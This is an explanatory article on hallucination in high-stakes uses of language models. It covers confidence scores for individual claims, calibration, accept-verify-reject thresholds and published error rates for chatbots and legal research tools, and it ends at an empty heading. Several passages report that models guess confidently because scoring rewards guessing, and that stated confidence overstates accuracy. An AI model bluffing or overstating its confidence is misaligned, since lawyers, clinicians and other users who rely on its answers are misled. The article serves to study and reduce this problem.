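# Hallucination in High-Stakes Use of Language Models and Confidence Scores for Individual Claims

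## What hallucinations, claims and confidence scores are

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. People use chatbots that run on such models to draft legal memos, summarise patient records and answer medical questions, and some of what the models write is false. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Often only some of the statements in an answer are hallucinations, so researchers have proposed giving each statement its own confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the statement is to be true, to help readers see which ones to check.

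### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

The definition has two halves because the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation research, where it described a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements about the world.

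These meanings can conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might count that as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies question answering would not. Liu and colleagues argue that every test of hallucination assumes a reference for what is true and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict, and that researchers should state both. They also allow a third verdict, "unknown", for statements the reference cannot settle. In legal work the reference is usually the published court opinion, and in a clinical summary it is the patient's record.

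Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for a kind of hallucination in which the answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes when someone asks the same question again. In their example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one, even with identical instructions. Repeating the question exposes this kind of error, but not a misconception that the model learned from its training text and repeats every time.

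### Why models state falsehoods fluently

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published an explanation of hallucination in September 2025. It covers how models learn and how developers score them.

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They master spelling and grammar because these follow patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but a model that hasn't learned it can still write a grammatical sentence that gives a date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the task of writing valid statements with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. They prove that, under conditions that pretraining tends to produce, a freshly pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task. They also derive a bound for arbitrary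 facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because these appear many times in the text.

This explanation fits citations less well. In the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that books and articles get mentioned in many places, so few facts about them should be one-offs, yet invented references have been a prominent problem. They suggest that a neural network is simply worse than a database at storing titles.

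Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors, and here the scoring comes in. Most of the popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can only help. A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, and abstaining (declining to answer) has none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the preprint, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

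| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranked by right answers alone, o4-mini wins, with nearly three times as many false ones.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1−*t*) points and "I don't know" loses none. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

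Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on four leading models of late 2025. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the safer system lower. With a one-point penalty for errors, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%. For the other three models, right answers also fell and the score with the penalty rose.

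This is good evidence that common scoring penalizes caution, but weaker evidence about how much of the hallucination in actual products comes from scoring, since OpenAI did release the model that abstains on half the questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) partly attributes hallucination to training from human ratings, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system which looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But such a system would be of little use to a lawyer with a new question. Any model useful enough to consult will sometimes be wrong, so its user needs some way to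 tell when.

### Claims, mixed answers and two levels of confidence

A claim is a single statement from an answer that someone can check on its own as true or false. Papers often call it an "atomic claim" or "atomic fact". Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They had three systems write biographies and paid people to check each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 facts in eight sentences, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Models have improved a good deal since 2023, but this mixing explains why researchers began checking individual claims instead of whole sentences. A reader who learns that a sentence is doubtful may still not know which part to doubt.

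A mixed answer contains both true and false claims. Splitting an answer into claims is called decomposition. This is usually done by another language model and has its own difficulties.

Here is an example. The memo, the case and the scores are all invented. A lawyer whose client lost a cargo to late delivery asks a model for a helpful precedent and receives this:

> In *Marlow v. Tessaly Freight* (Supreme Court of Ohio, 2011), the court wrote: "A promised date is a term of the bargain." The holding supports our client.

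These two sentences make four claims about the case, each with a confidence score:

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| The case exists | 0.98 |
| The named court decided it in the named year | 0.97 |
| The opinion contains the quoted sentence | 0.60 |
| The holding supports the client | 0.75 |

Three of the four claims can be true only if the case exists, so none of those three should score above 0.98. A search settles whether the case exists, but deciding whether its holding supports the client takes legal judgment, and two lawyers might disagree. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly to avoid debatable statements like that one, which are common in real memos.

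The table shows claim-level confidence, a separate score for each claim. Response-level confidence is one score for the whole answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) represents an answer as a set of claims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ. Each claim *c*ᵢ has a confidence *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a truth label *z*ᵢ, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if not. A response-level score has no such obvious target. It might estimate the chance that every claim is true, or the share of claims that are true. If three of an answer's four claims are true, the first target counts the whole answer as an error and the second gives it 0.75.

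However one interprets a response's confidence score, a person who knows only that the score is 0.7 cannot tell which sentence to trust. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its main reason for scoring individual claims. Claim scores can be averaged into a response-level score, as in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), but nobody can recover the claim scores from the average.

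Confidence scores come from several sources. Stated confidence is a score that the model gives in words or numbers when asked. Sampling agreement is how often a claim recurs when the model answers the same question repeatedly, so a claim that appears in eight of ten answers gets 0.8. Developers with access to the model's internal word probabilities can also use those. Abbasli and colleagues allow for a weighted average of sampling agreement and one of the other two signals. Like asking twice, sampling agreement catches confabulations but gives a high score to any falsehood that the model repeats consistently.

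### Calibration and discrimination

A claim with a score of 0.75 does not necessarily have a 75% chance of being true. Calibration is the agreement between scores and success rates. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the standard comparison to weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Likewise, about nine in ten claims with a score of 0.9 should be true. If only seven in ten are true, the gap is 0.2, and the scores are overconfident.

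The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the claims into groups ("bins") with similar scores, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of claims, *M* the number of bins, |*B*ₘ| the number of claims in bin *m*, acc the share of them that are true, and conf their average score. A lower ECE is better. Adding ten claims with a score of 0.6, six of them true, to the ten above gives two bins, with gaps between acc and conf of 0.2 and 0. Each bin holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.1.

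Although the ECE is 0.1, the high-scoring bin is off by 0.2, and a busy reader would accept that bin's claims without checking them. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.2. The ECE can also change with the choice of bins, even when the scores stay the same. Pavlovic shows that going from five bins to ten in a small example leaves half of them empty and others with a single item.

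Calibration is also a property of many claims, so nobody can tell from the memo alone whether its four scores are calibrated. Testing calibration requires a large set of claims already known to be true or false, and the result may not apply to a different model or kind of question. Training can also worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

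Perfectly calibrated scores can still be useless for choosing which claims to check. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true and a system gives every claim a score of 0.7. All the claims fall in one bin with a gap of zero, so the ECE is also zero, but the scores don't distinguish the 30 false claims from the 70 true ones.

They lack discrimination, the ability to score true claims above false ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one, an interpretation adapted from Farquhar and colleagues. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose three true claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of a true claim with a false one, the true claim scores higher in all but the pair of 0.6 and 0.7,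 so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. When every claim has the same score, the AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half.

Calibration can also get worse while the order of the scores stays the same. Halving every score in the last example leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the order is unchanged, but the numbers no longer mean what they did. Common recalibration methods stretch or squeeze scores in this way. Abbasli and colleagues point out that these methods can therefore improve calibration without making bad claims easier to pick out. A lawyer with time to check only one claim in the memo needs the order to be right, but deciding whether a claim at 0.97 needs checking at all requires the number itself to be right.

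### What "high-stakes" means

A user can accept a claim and use it unchecked, reject it and drop it unchecked, or verify it by checking it before deciding whether to use it. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. Rejecting a claim can also be a mistake, since the claim may have been true and useful.

A use is high-stakes when acting on a false claim would do harm that far outweighs the effort of checking it. Finding the quoted sentence in the Ohio opinion might take the lawyer ten minutes, while a made-up quotation in a filed brief could damage the client's case and the lawyer's standing. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. The stakes depend on the use rather than the subject, so the same false sentence about the case would be harmless in a pub quiz. Checking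 still takes some effort, and a lawyer who could verify every claim without any would not need confidence scores.

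## Why one confidence score cannot say which statement to check

The lawyer's four-claim memo about *Marlow v. Tessaly Freight* has scores of 0.98 for the case's existence, 0.97 for its court and year, 0.60 for the quotation and 0.75 for the holding. The argument against replacing these with a single score is mostly arithmetic and needs no data on how models behave. It holds up well for long answers and moderate stakes, but it is weaker at very high stakes.

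### Three summaries of four scores

The mean of the four scores is 0.825, which is the expected share of true claims if the scores are calibrated, whether or not the claims depend on one another. The lowest score is 0.60. The product of all four is 0.43, which is the chance that the whole memo is true if the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the chance of any other. A developer could reasonably label any of these numbers "confidence", and users also differ in how they read such a label. Depending on which number is shown, the same memo would look fairly safe, doubtful, or more likely than not to contain an error.

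Choosing one summary score and explaining it would remove the ambiguity, but the lawyer still wouldn't know which claim to check. If the scores of the quotation and the holding were swapped, the holding would have the lowest score and most need checking, but the mean, the minimum and the product would all stay the same.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared several ways of combining the confidence scores for individual claims into one score, using long answers from five models. The mean tracked an answer's overall accuracy best, and using the minimum instead lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The design of the comparison favoured the mean, though, because accuracy was measured as the share of an answer's claims that were true. According to the same study, the minimum may suit high-risk uses, where flagging any unsupported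 claim matters more than estimating the average.

### Claims that stand or fall together

The figure of 0.43 depends on an assumption that is false for this memo, because three of the memo's claims can be true only if the case exists.

Without independence, the four scores only set limits on the chance that the whole memo is true. That chance can't exceed 0.60, the score of the least certain claim. It also can't fall below 0.30, because the four chances of error (0.02, 0.03, 0.40 and 0.25) add up to 0.70, and the chance of at least one error reaches that total only if no two errors ever occur together. Knowing how the claims depend on each other narrows the range a little. If the case is invented, the other three claims are false too, so their chances of error already include that 2%. Counting it once instead of four times raises the lower limit to 0.36.

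Claim scores therefore leave something out too. Nobody can work out from them alone the chance that a whole answer is true.

Dependence also matters to anyone who deletes doubtful claims. A method by Mohri and Hashimoto removes every claim that scores below a cut-off. They use answers that people have already checked to set the cut-off so that a chosen share of the filtered answers, say 90%, contains no false claim. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes an algebra problem about points on a line where the filter made the argument impossible to follow. It removed a correct expression for the slope but kept the next step, which set that expression equal to another one. The paper's method has GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only together with the claims that support it. On mathematical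 problems, it reached 90% accuracy by this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the original claims.

According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), treating claims as independent works for recalling facts, as in a biography, but fails for reasoning, and the true dependencies between claims may be unavailable in practice. Writing a legal memo involves both recalling a case's court and year and reasoning from its holding to the client's position. Abbasli and colleagues list confidence for interdependent claims as an open problem.

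### When to accept, reject or verify

What the lawyer should do with a score depends on what mistakes and checks cost. Let a true claim be worth *B* if the lawyer uses it, let a false one cost *L* if the lawyer uses it, and let a dropped claim be worth nothing. A check costs *c* and, for now, always gives the right answer. For a claim whose chance of being true is *p*, the expected values are:

$$\text{accept: } pB-(1-p)L \qquad \text{verify: } pB-c \qquad \text{reject: } 0$$

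Verifying a claim is better than rejecting it when *pB* is more than *c*, which means *p* is above *c*/*B*. Verifying is better than accepting when the expected loss it prevents, (1−*p*)*L*, is more than *c*, which means *p* is below 1−*c*/*L*. The lawyer should therefore reject claims with *p* below *c*/*B*, accept those with *p* above 1−*c*/*L*, and verify those in between.

Take *B* = 5, *L* = 20 and *c* = 1. The cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.95, and the memo works out as follows:

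| Claim | Score | Accept | Verify | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case exists | 0.98 | 4.50 | 3.90 | Accept |
| Court and year | 0.97 | 4.25 | 3.85 | Accept |
| Quotation | 0.60 | −5.00 | 2.00 | Verify |
| Holding | 0.75 | −1.25 | 2.75 | Verify |
| Total | | 2.50 | 12.50 | 13.50 |

Deciding claim by claim whether to verify yields an expected total of 13.5, compared with 12.5 for verifying every claim and 2.5 for accepting every claim. These totals hold even if the claims aren't independent, because expected values add either way.

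Most of the improvement over blind acceptance comes from checking at all. A lawyer who saw only one score, whether 0.825, 0.60 or 0.43, would verify the whole memo, because all three fall between the cut-offs. That yields 12.5. Using the claim scores adds one more point, because skipping two checks saves 2 and leaving those two claims unchecked adds an expected loss of 1.

The advantage grows with the length of the answer. Suppose an answer has 35 claims, about as many as one of the biographies in Min and colleagues' study, with 30 scoring 0.99 and five scoring 0.60. The mean is 0.93, below the upper cut-off, so a reader with only the mean would check all 35 claims, for an expected total of 128.5. A reader with a score for each claim would check only the five that score 0.60, for an expected total of 152.5. A high mean can also hide a bad claim. If 19 claims score 0.99 and one scores 0.30,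 the mean is 0.96, and a reader relying on it would accept a claim that is probably false.

The memo's small advantage disappears if one check can settle several claims. Someone who opens the opinion to look for the quotation will also see that the case exists, which court decided it and when. Two checks, of the quotation and the holding, then settle all four claims, and the total rises to 14.5. But a lawyer with no scores would also get 14.5 by reading the opinion. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when an AI agent should re-check a stored fact before acting on it. It allows for such overlap between checks and for facts that no available check can settle.

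With these values of *B* and *L*, the middle band disappears once *c* reaches 4. No check is then worthwhile, and the lawyer should accept claims with confidence above 0.8 and reject those below. In general, the break-even point between accepting and rejecting is *L*/(*B*+*L*). Kalai and colleagues' proposed test instructions are based on the same calculation.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If a mistake carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of *c*, the system should choose one class when its probability is above 1−*c*, choose the other when it is below *c*, and decline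 in between. The lawyer's rule gives the same cut-offs when *B* and *L* are both 1.

The word "reject" can mislead because it has a different meaning in this literature than it does for a lawyer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that a system that rejects an item makes no prediction and may pass the item to a human expert. This corresponds to verifying a claim, whereas a lawyer who rejects a claim drops it for good.

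Medicine has a similar rule, the threshold approach, which *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. As de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) describe it in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a doctor should withhold treatment when the disease is unlikely enough, treat without testing when it is likely enough, and test in between. They report estimates based on South African clinicians' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, testing made sense when the chance of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range was lower, from 0.08% to 23%, because a missed case would do more harm.

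Doctors don't necessarily follow such calculations. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis when no further test is available was around a 2–3% probability of disease, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. Part of the gap may reflect values that the formula leaves out, such as regret at harming a patient by treating unnecessarily. *The threshold model revisited* reports that clinicians make little use of the model at the bedside. A lawyer with good confidence scores might also ignore the calculated cut-offs.

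Someone also has to choose values for *B*, *L* and *c*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that the cost of declining is hard to state in some applications, and describes an alternative, which is to set a tolerable error rate and decide as many cases as possible within it. A law firm might find it easier to set a limit of one false claim per hundred unchecked claims than to assign a cost to an invented quotation.

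### Tests with language models

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, apply the rule to language models. They assume that each output has an easily obtained score and that a more demanding check can settle whether the output is correct. They prove that if the score is calibrated, at least one optimal policy sets two cut-offs and checks the outputs whose scores fall between them.

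Kiyani and colleagues tried an adaptive version on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposes one digit at a time. Each digit is something like a claim, and one wrong digit often makes the rest of the puzzle unsolvable. Checking every digit solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.32 resource-intensive checks per puzzle. Checking selectively solved 43.1% with 2.87 of these checks, 46% fewer. Using none of them solved 33.6%. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the system scored complete solutions. Selective checking got 60% right with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when the system checked everything. Kiyani and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the scores come close to 0 or 1, since a score in the middle doesn't remove the need for a check.

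Their system also checks a small random sample of the outputs it would otherwise accept or reject outright. Without these checks, it could keep accepting false outputs with no evidence that its cut-off was too low. A law firm that never checked high-scoring claims would have the same problem. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the approach to several cheap scoring systems, because one that works well on easy questions may become overconfident on hard ones. On mathematics, logic and factual tasks, choosing among the systems gave higher accuracy at lower cost than using a single system.

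These results favour the rule, but Sudoku digits and final answers to mathematics problems are either right or wrong, unlike many legal judgments.

### Rising stakes

Whether an agent should check a statement can depend on how it will use the statement, even when the confidence score stays the same. Wang and colleagues give the example of a stored shipping address with a confidence of 0.72. An agent can reasonably use the address to send routine printed documents without confirming it, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

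In the memo, raising *L* pushes up the cut-off for accepting a claim:

| *L* | Accept above | Accept everything | Verify everything | Claim by claim | Claims to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 14.25 | Quotation, holding |
| 20 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | Quotation, holding |
| 40 | 0.975 | −11.5 | 12.5 | 12.7 | All but the case's existence |
| 100 | 0.99 | −53.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | All four |

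The claim scores help only when *L* is between 2.5 and 50, and they help most toward the lower end of that range. When *L* is 2.5 or less, the lawyer may as well accept all four claims. At *L* = 50, even the score of 0.98 no longer justifies skipping a check, so at *L* = 100 the lawyer must check every claim.

If a check takes ten minutes, *L* = 50 corresponds to a loss of a little over eight hours. A lawyer could easily lose more than a day's work over an invented quotation in a filed brief, so with scores like these the lawyer should check every claim before filing. Scores could still save work at such stakes, but only if many of them were above 0.99 and those high scores were accurate.

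The stakes can also vary within one answer. A wrong year might be a minor embarrassment, with *L* = 5, while a false quotation in the same memo has *L* = 100. The cut-offs for accepting the two claims would be 0.80 and 0.99. If both scored 0.9, the year would be accepted but the quotation would need checking, and a response-level score cannot show that difference.

Models handle rising penalties for wrong answers badly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could answer a question or abstain, with a penalty *λ* for a wrong answer and zero points for abstaining. The expected loss from making the wrong choice is 1+*λ* times the distance between the model's confidence and the cut-off for answering, so the same misjudgment loses more points as the penalty rises. On two very hard question sets, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, average scores fell below zero as the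 penalties rose, so the models would have scored higher by always abstaining.

### What happens when the scores are wrong

The rule assumes each score is accurate. Suppose claims with a score of 0.97 are true only 80% of the time. Based on the score, accepting a claim has a slightly higher expected value than checking it, 4.25 against 3.85. At the true rate, accepting is worth 0 and checking is worth 3, so a lawyer who follows the rule loses 3 in expected value on each such claim.

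A gap of that size is realistic. Sánchez (2026) found in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers to questions about financial documents but was right about 82% of the time. However, the test had only 41 questions, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

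This is harder to guard against when the stakes are high. At *L* = 20, a score of 0.97 can be two percentage points too high before accepting the claim becomes a mistake. At *L* = 100, the lawyer may accept only claims scored above 0.99, and has to trust that fewer than 1% of them are false. To be 95% sure of that, someone would have to check about 300 such claims and find no errors.

Scores for true and false claims can also be too similar to save a reader much checking. In a small audit of biographies in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the average score was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones. The second figure is rough because there were only five contradicted claims. But both averages lie between 0.2 and 0.95, so a reader who followed the rule with the memo's costs would check a typical true claim as well as a typical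 false one.

### Checks that can err

So far a check has always given the right answer. A search for a case in a good legal database comes close to that, but a colleague's reading of the holding does not. Let a check be right with probability *r*, whether the claim is true or false. If the lawyer uses a claim only when it passes, checking is worth:

$$prB-(1-p)(1-r)L-c$$

With *r* = 0.9 and *L* = 20, checking the quotation is worth 0.9 instead of 2, and checking the holding is worth about 1.9 instead of 2.75. Both checks are still worth doing. Checking whether the case exists would now be pointless even if it cost nothing. A failed check would lower the chance that the case exists from 0.98 to 0.84, which is still above the break-even point of 0.8, so a lawyer who could not check again would use the claim either way. Wang and colleagues base their method on the principle that a check has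 value only if its result could change the decision. In a simulated environment for agents that use software tools, their method reduced the average cost of checking by 34% compared with a fixed policy that had the same information.

They also prove that with fallible checks, rising stakes move the best choice from acting, to checking, to declining without a check, though the checking stage can be missing if checks cost too much. At *L* = 100, the lawyer should drop the memo's quotation without checking it. Passing a check would raise its chance of being true from 0.60 to 0.93, but using any claim at those stakes requires more than 0.95. Checking the holding isn't quite worthwhile either. Passing would raise its chance of being true to 0.96, which is just enough, but the expected benefit is slightly less than the cost of the check. A perfect check would remain worthwhile for both claims however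 high the stakes, since it costs 1 and the expected value of using each claim only if it is true is 3 for the quotation and 3.75 for the holding.

Imperfect checks make claim scores somewhat useful again at high stakes. With perfect checks and *L* = 100, the lawyer verified everything and the scores made no difference. With checks that are right 90% of the time, the lawyer should verify the case's existence and its court and year, and drop the other two claims. That yields about 6.3, compared with 3.9 for checking everything. The scores now help separate claims worth checking from claims not worth the risk. However, the two dropped claims are the ones that made the memo useful to the client.

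Real checks rarely produce false positives and false negatives at the same rate. Finding the opinion in a database proves that the case exists, but failing to find it may only mean that the database is incomplete. The medical formulas that de Rooij and colleagues review therefore use separate rates for how often a test detects the disease when it is present and how often it gives a negative result for a healthy patient.

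### When one score is enough

If the lawyer asks only what year the court decided *Marlow*, the answer contains one claim. The mean, minimum and product are then the same number, and the lawyer does not have to work out which claim to check.

One score can also be enough when an action requires every claim to hold. A nurse who takes a drug, a dose and a route of administration from a model's answer needs all three to be right. For deciding whether to act, a direct and well-calibrated estimate of the chance that the whole answer is true would be more useful than separate scores, which only set upper and lower limits on that chance.

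Even so, the separate scores help someone who decides to check. Suppose the lawyer can use the memo only if all four claims are true, and stops checking at the first false one. If the claims are independent, checking from the lowest score up takes about 2.5 checks on average, compared with about 3.6 from the highest score down.

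## Records from courts, clinics and chat services

The work that claim scores could save depends on how errors are spread across real answers. One score per answer would nearly be enough if most answers were flawless and a few were wrong throughout. But if an answer contains a single false claim among true ones, the reader needs to know which claim is false. Evidence on how errors are spread comes from OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT answers, court rulings on faulty legal filings, and medical notes in which clinicians marked errors.

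### Two error rates for ChatGPT

A company that releases a model usually publishes a system card, a report on how the model did in tests of safety and accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI charted the results for two GPT-5 models and their predecessors, all with web browsing turned on:

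| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Newer models have surpassed all four. The figures are still useful because they include both rates and the length of the answers, from which we can infer something about where the errors were.

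The thinking model averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer, and 4.5% of its claims were wrong. That works out to about 7.5 claims per answer, of which 0.34 were wrong. If those errors were spread randomly across answers, about 29% of answers would contain at least one. OpenAI reports a major error in only 4.8% of answers.

Part of the gap arises because the claim rate counts both minor and major errors, while the answer rate counts only major ones. A slightly wrong date, for example, might raise the first without affecting the second. Errors may also cluster in a few bad answers, as when a model confuses two people with the same name and gets everything after that wrong. But clustering is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If every wrong claim had been a major error, the bad answers would have needed about seven wrong claims each, nearly as many claims as an average answer contains. Most of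 the errors were therefore probably minor, but the published figures don't show how many, or how tightly the major ones clustered.

The number of claims matters too, because each one could be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives this as the reason error rates are far lower for claims than for whole answers. According to the news site Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of answers.

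The same article gives GPT-5 Thinking a claim rate of 1.1% and an answer rate of 7.3%, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in August. The prompts, the grader or the model must have changed in between, so these rates are only safe to compare within one test.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also breaks the results down by topic. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including legal and regulatory questions and financial and tax questions. Even if only 1% of claims were false and the errors were independent, a memo with 35 claims would have a 30% chance of containing at least one false claim. The average claim would have a 0.99 probability of being true, which is exactly the cut-off that applies when accepting a false claim is a hundred times as bad as having to check one. The prompts came from ChatGPT users in general, and a lawyer's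 questions may be harder.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave answers without errors 93.9% of the time with search and 88.0% without it, so removing search about doubled the share of answers with an error.

All these rates depend on the grading model. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had people independently assess the extracted claims, and their assessments matched the grader's 75% of the time. Staff who reviewed the disagreements concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people. They may be right, but a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The ranking of the models is probably more trustworthy than the rates.

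### Better claims, longer answers

In 2026 OpenAI switched its published tests to a harder set of conversations, which users had flagged for factual errors. On these, GPT-5.5, whose *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) appeared in April, improved much more in the accuracy of individual claims than in the share of answers with any error. Its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, according to a finding Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT 5.5*. The share of answers with any error fell by only 3%, as Karo Zieminski reports in a newsletter. Both writers attribute the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

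A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose 5% of claims are false and an answer contains 20 of them. If errors are independent, the answer has a 64% chance of containing at least one. If the error rate then falls by 23%, to 3.85%, but the answer grows to 25 claims, that chance is still 63%. Someone who looked only at whole answers would see hardly any progress, although each claim had become less likely to be false.

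For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI reports how often an answer to a flagged conversation contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged, but doesn't give a claim rate for this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does the same. GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on these measures, but OpenAI warns against reading the rates as estimates for ordinary use, because the conversations were chosen for being prone to hallucination.

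Anthropic reports that on factual questions without access to sources, its model Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 did and gives both more right and more wrong answers. So newer models don't necessarily make fewer false statements, at least when they can't look anything up. The share of false claims in current models' everyday answers remains uncertain.

### Tests of legal research tools

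A general chatbot may answer a legal question using only what it learned in training. Products sold to law firms first search a database of legal documents and give the results to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some vendors advertised these products as free of hallucinations.

Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested that promise in *Hallucination-Free?* They registered their method in advance and put about 200 questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4. Some were ordinary research questions. Others concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, or contained a false premise that a good answer should correct. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support its claims.

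The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also notes. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI were at the lower end and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was at the upper end. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated more often than all three. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it gave incomplete answers, or none, to most of the questions.

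These rates are for whole answers, so they shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's rates, which are for individual claims. An answer with nine sound statements and one citation to the wrong case counts as a hallucination here. The tools have also changed since the test. The study does show that a tool that searches real documents can still cite a real source that doesn't support the statement attached to it. A reader who sees a working link to a real court opinion may assume the statement has been checked.

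In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn reviewed 114 US cases up to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors known or suspected to come from AI. The software was identified in only 34 of them. ChatGPT was involved in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six and LexisNexis's AI tools in three.

### What courts have recorded

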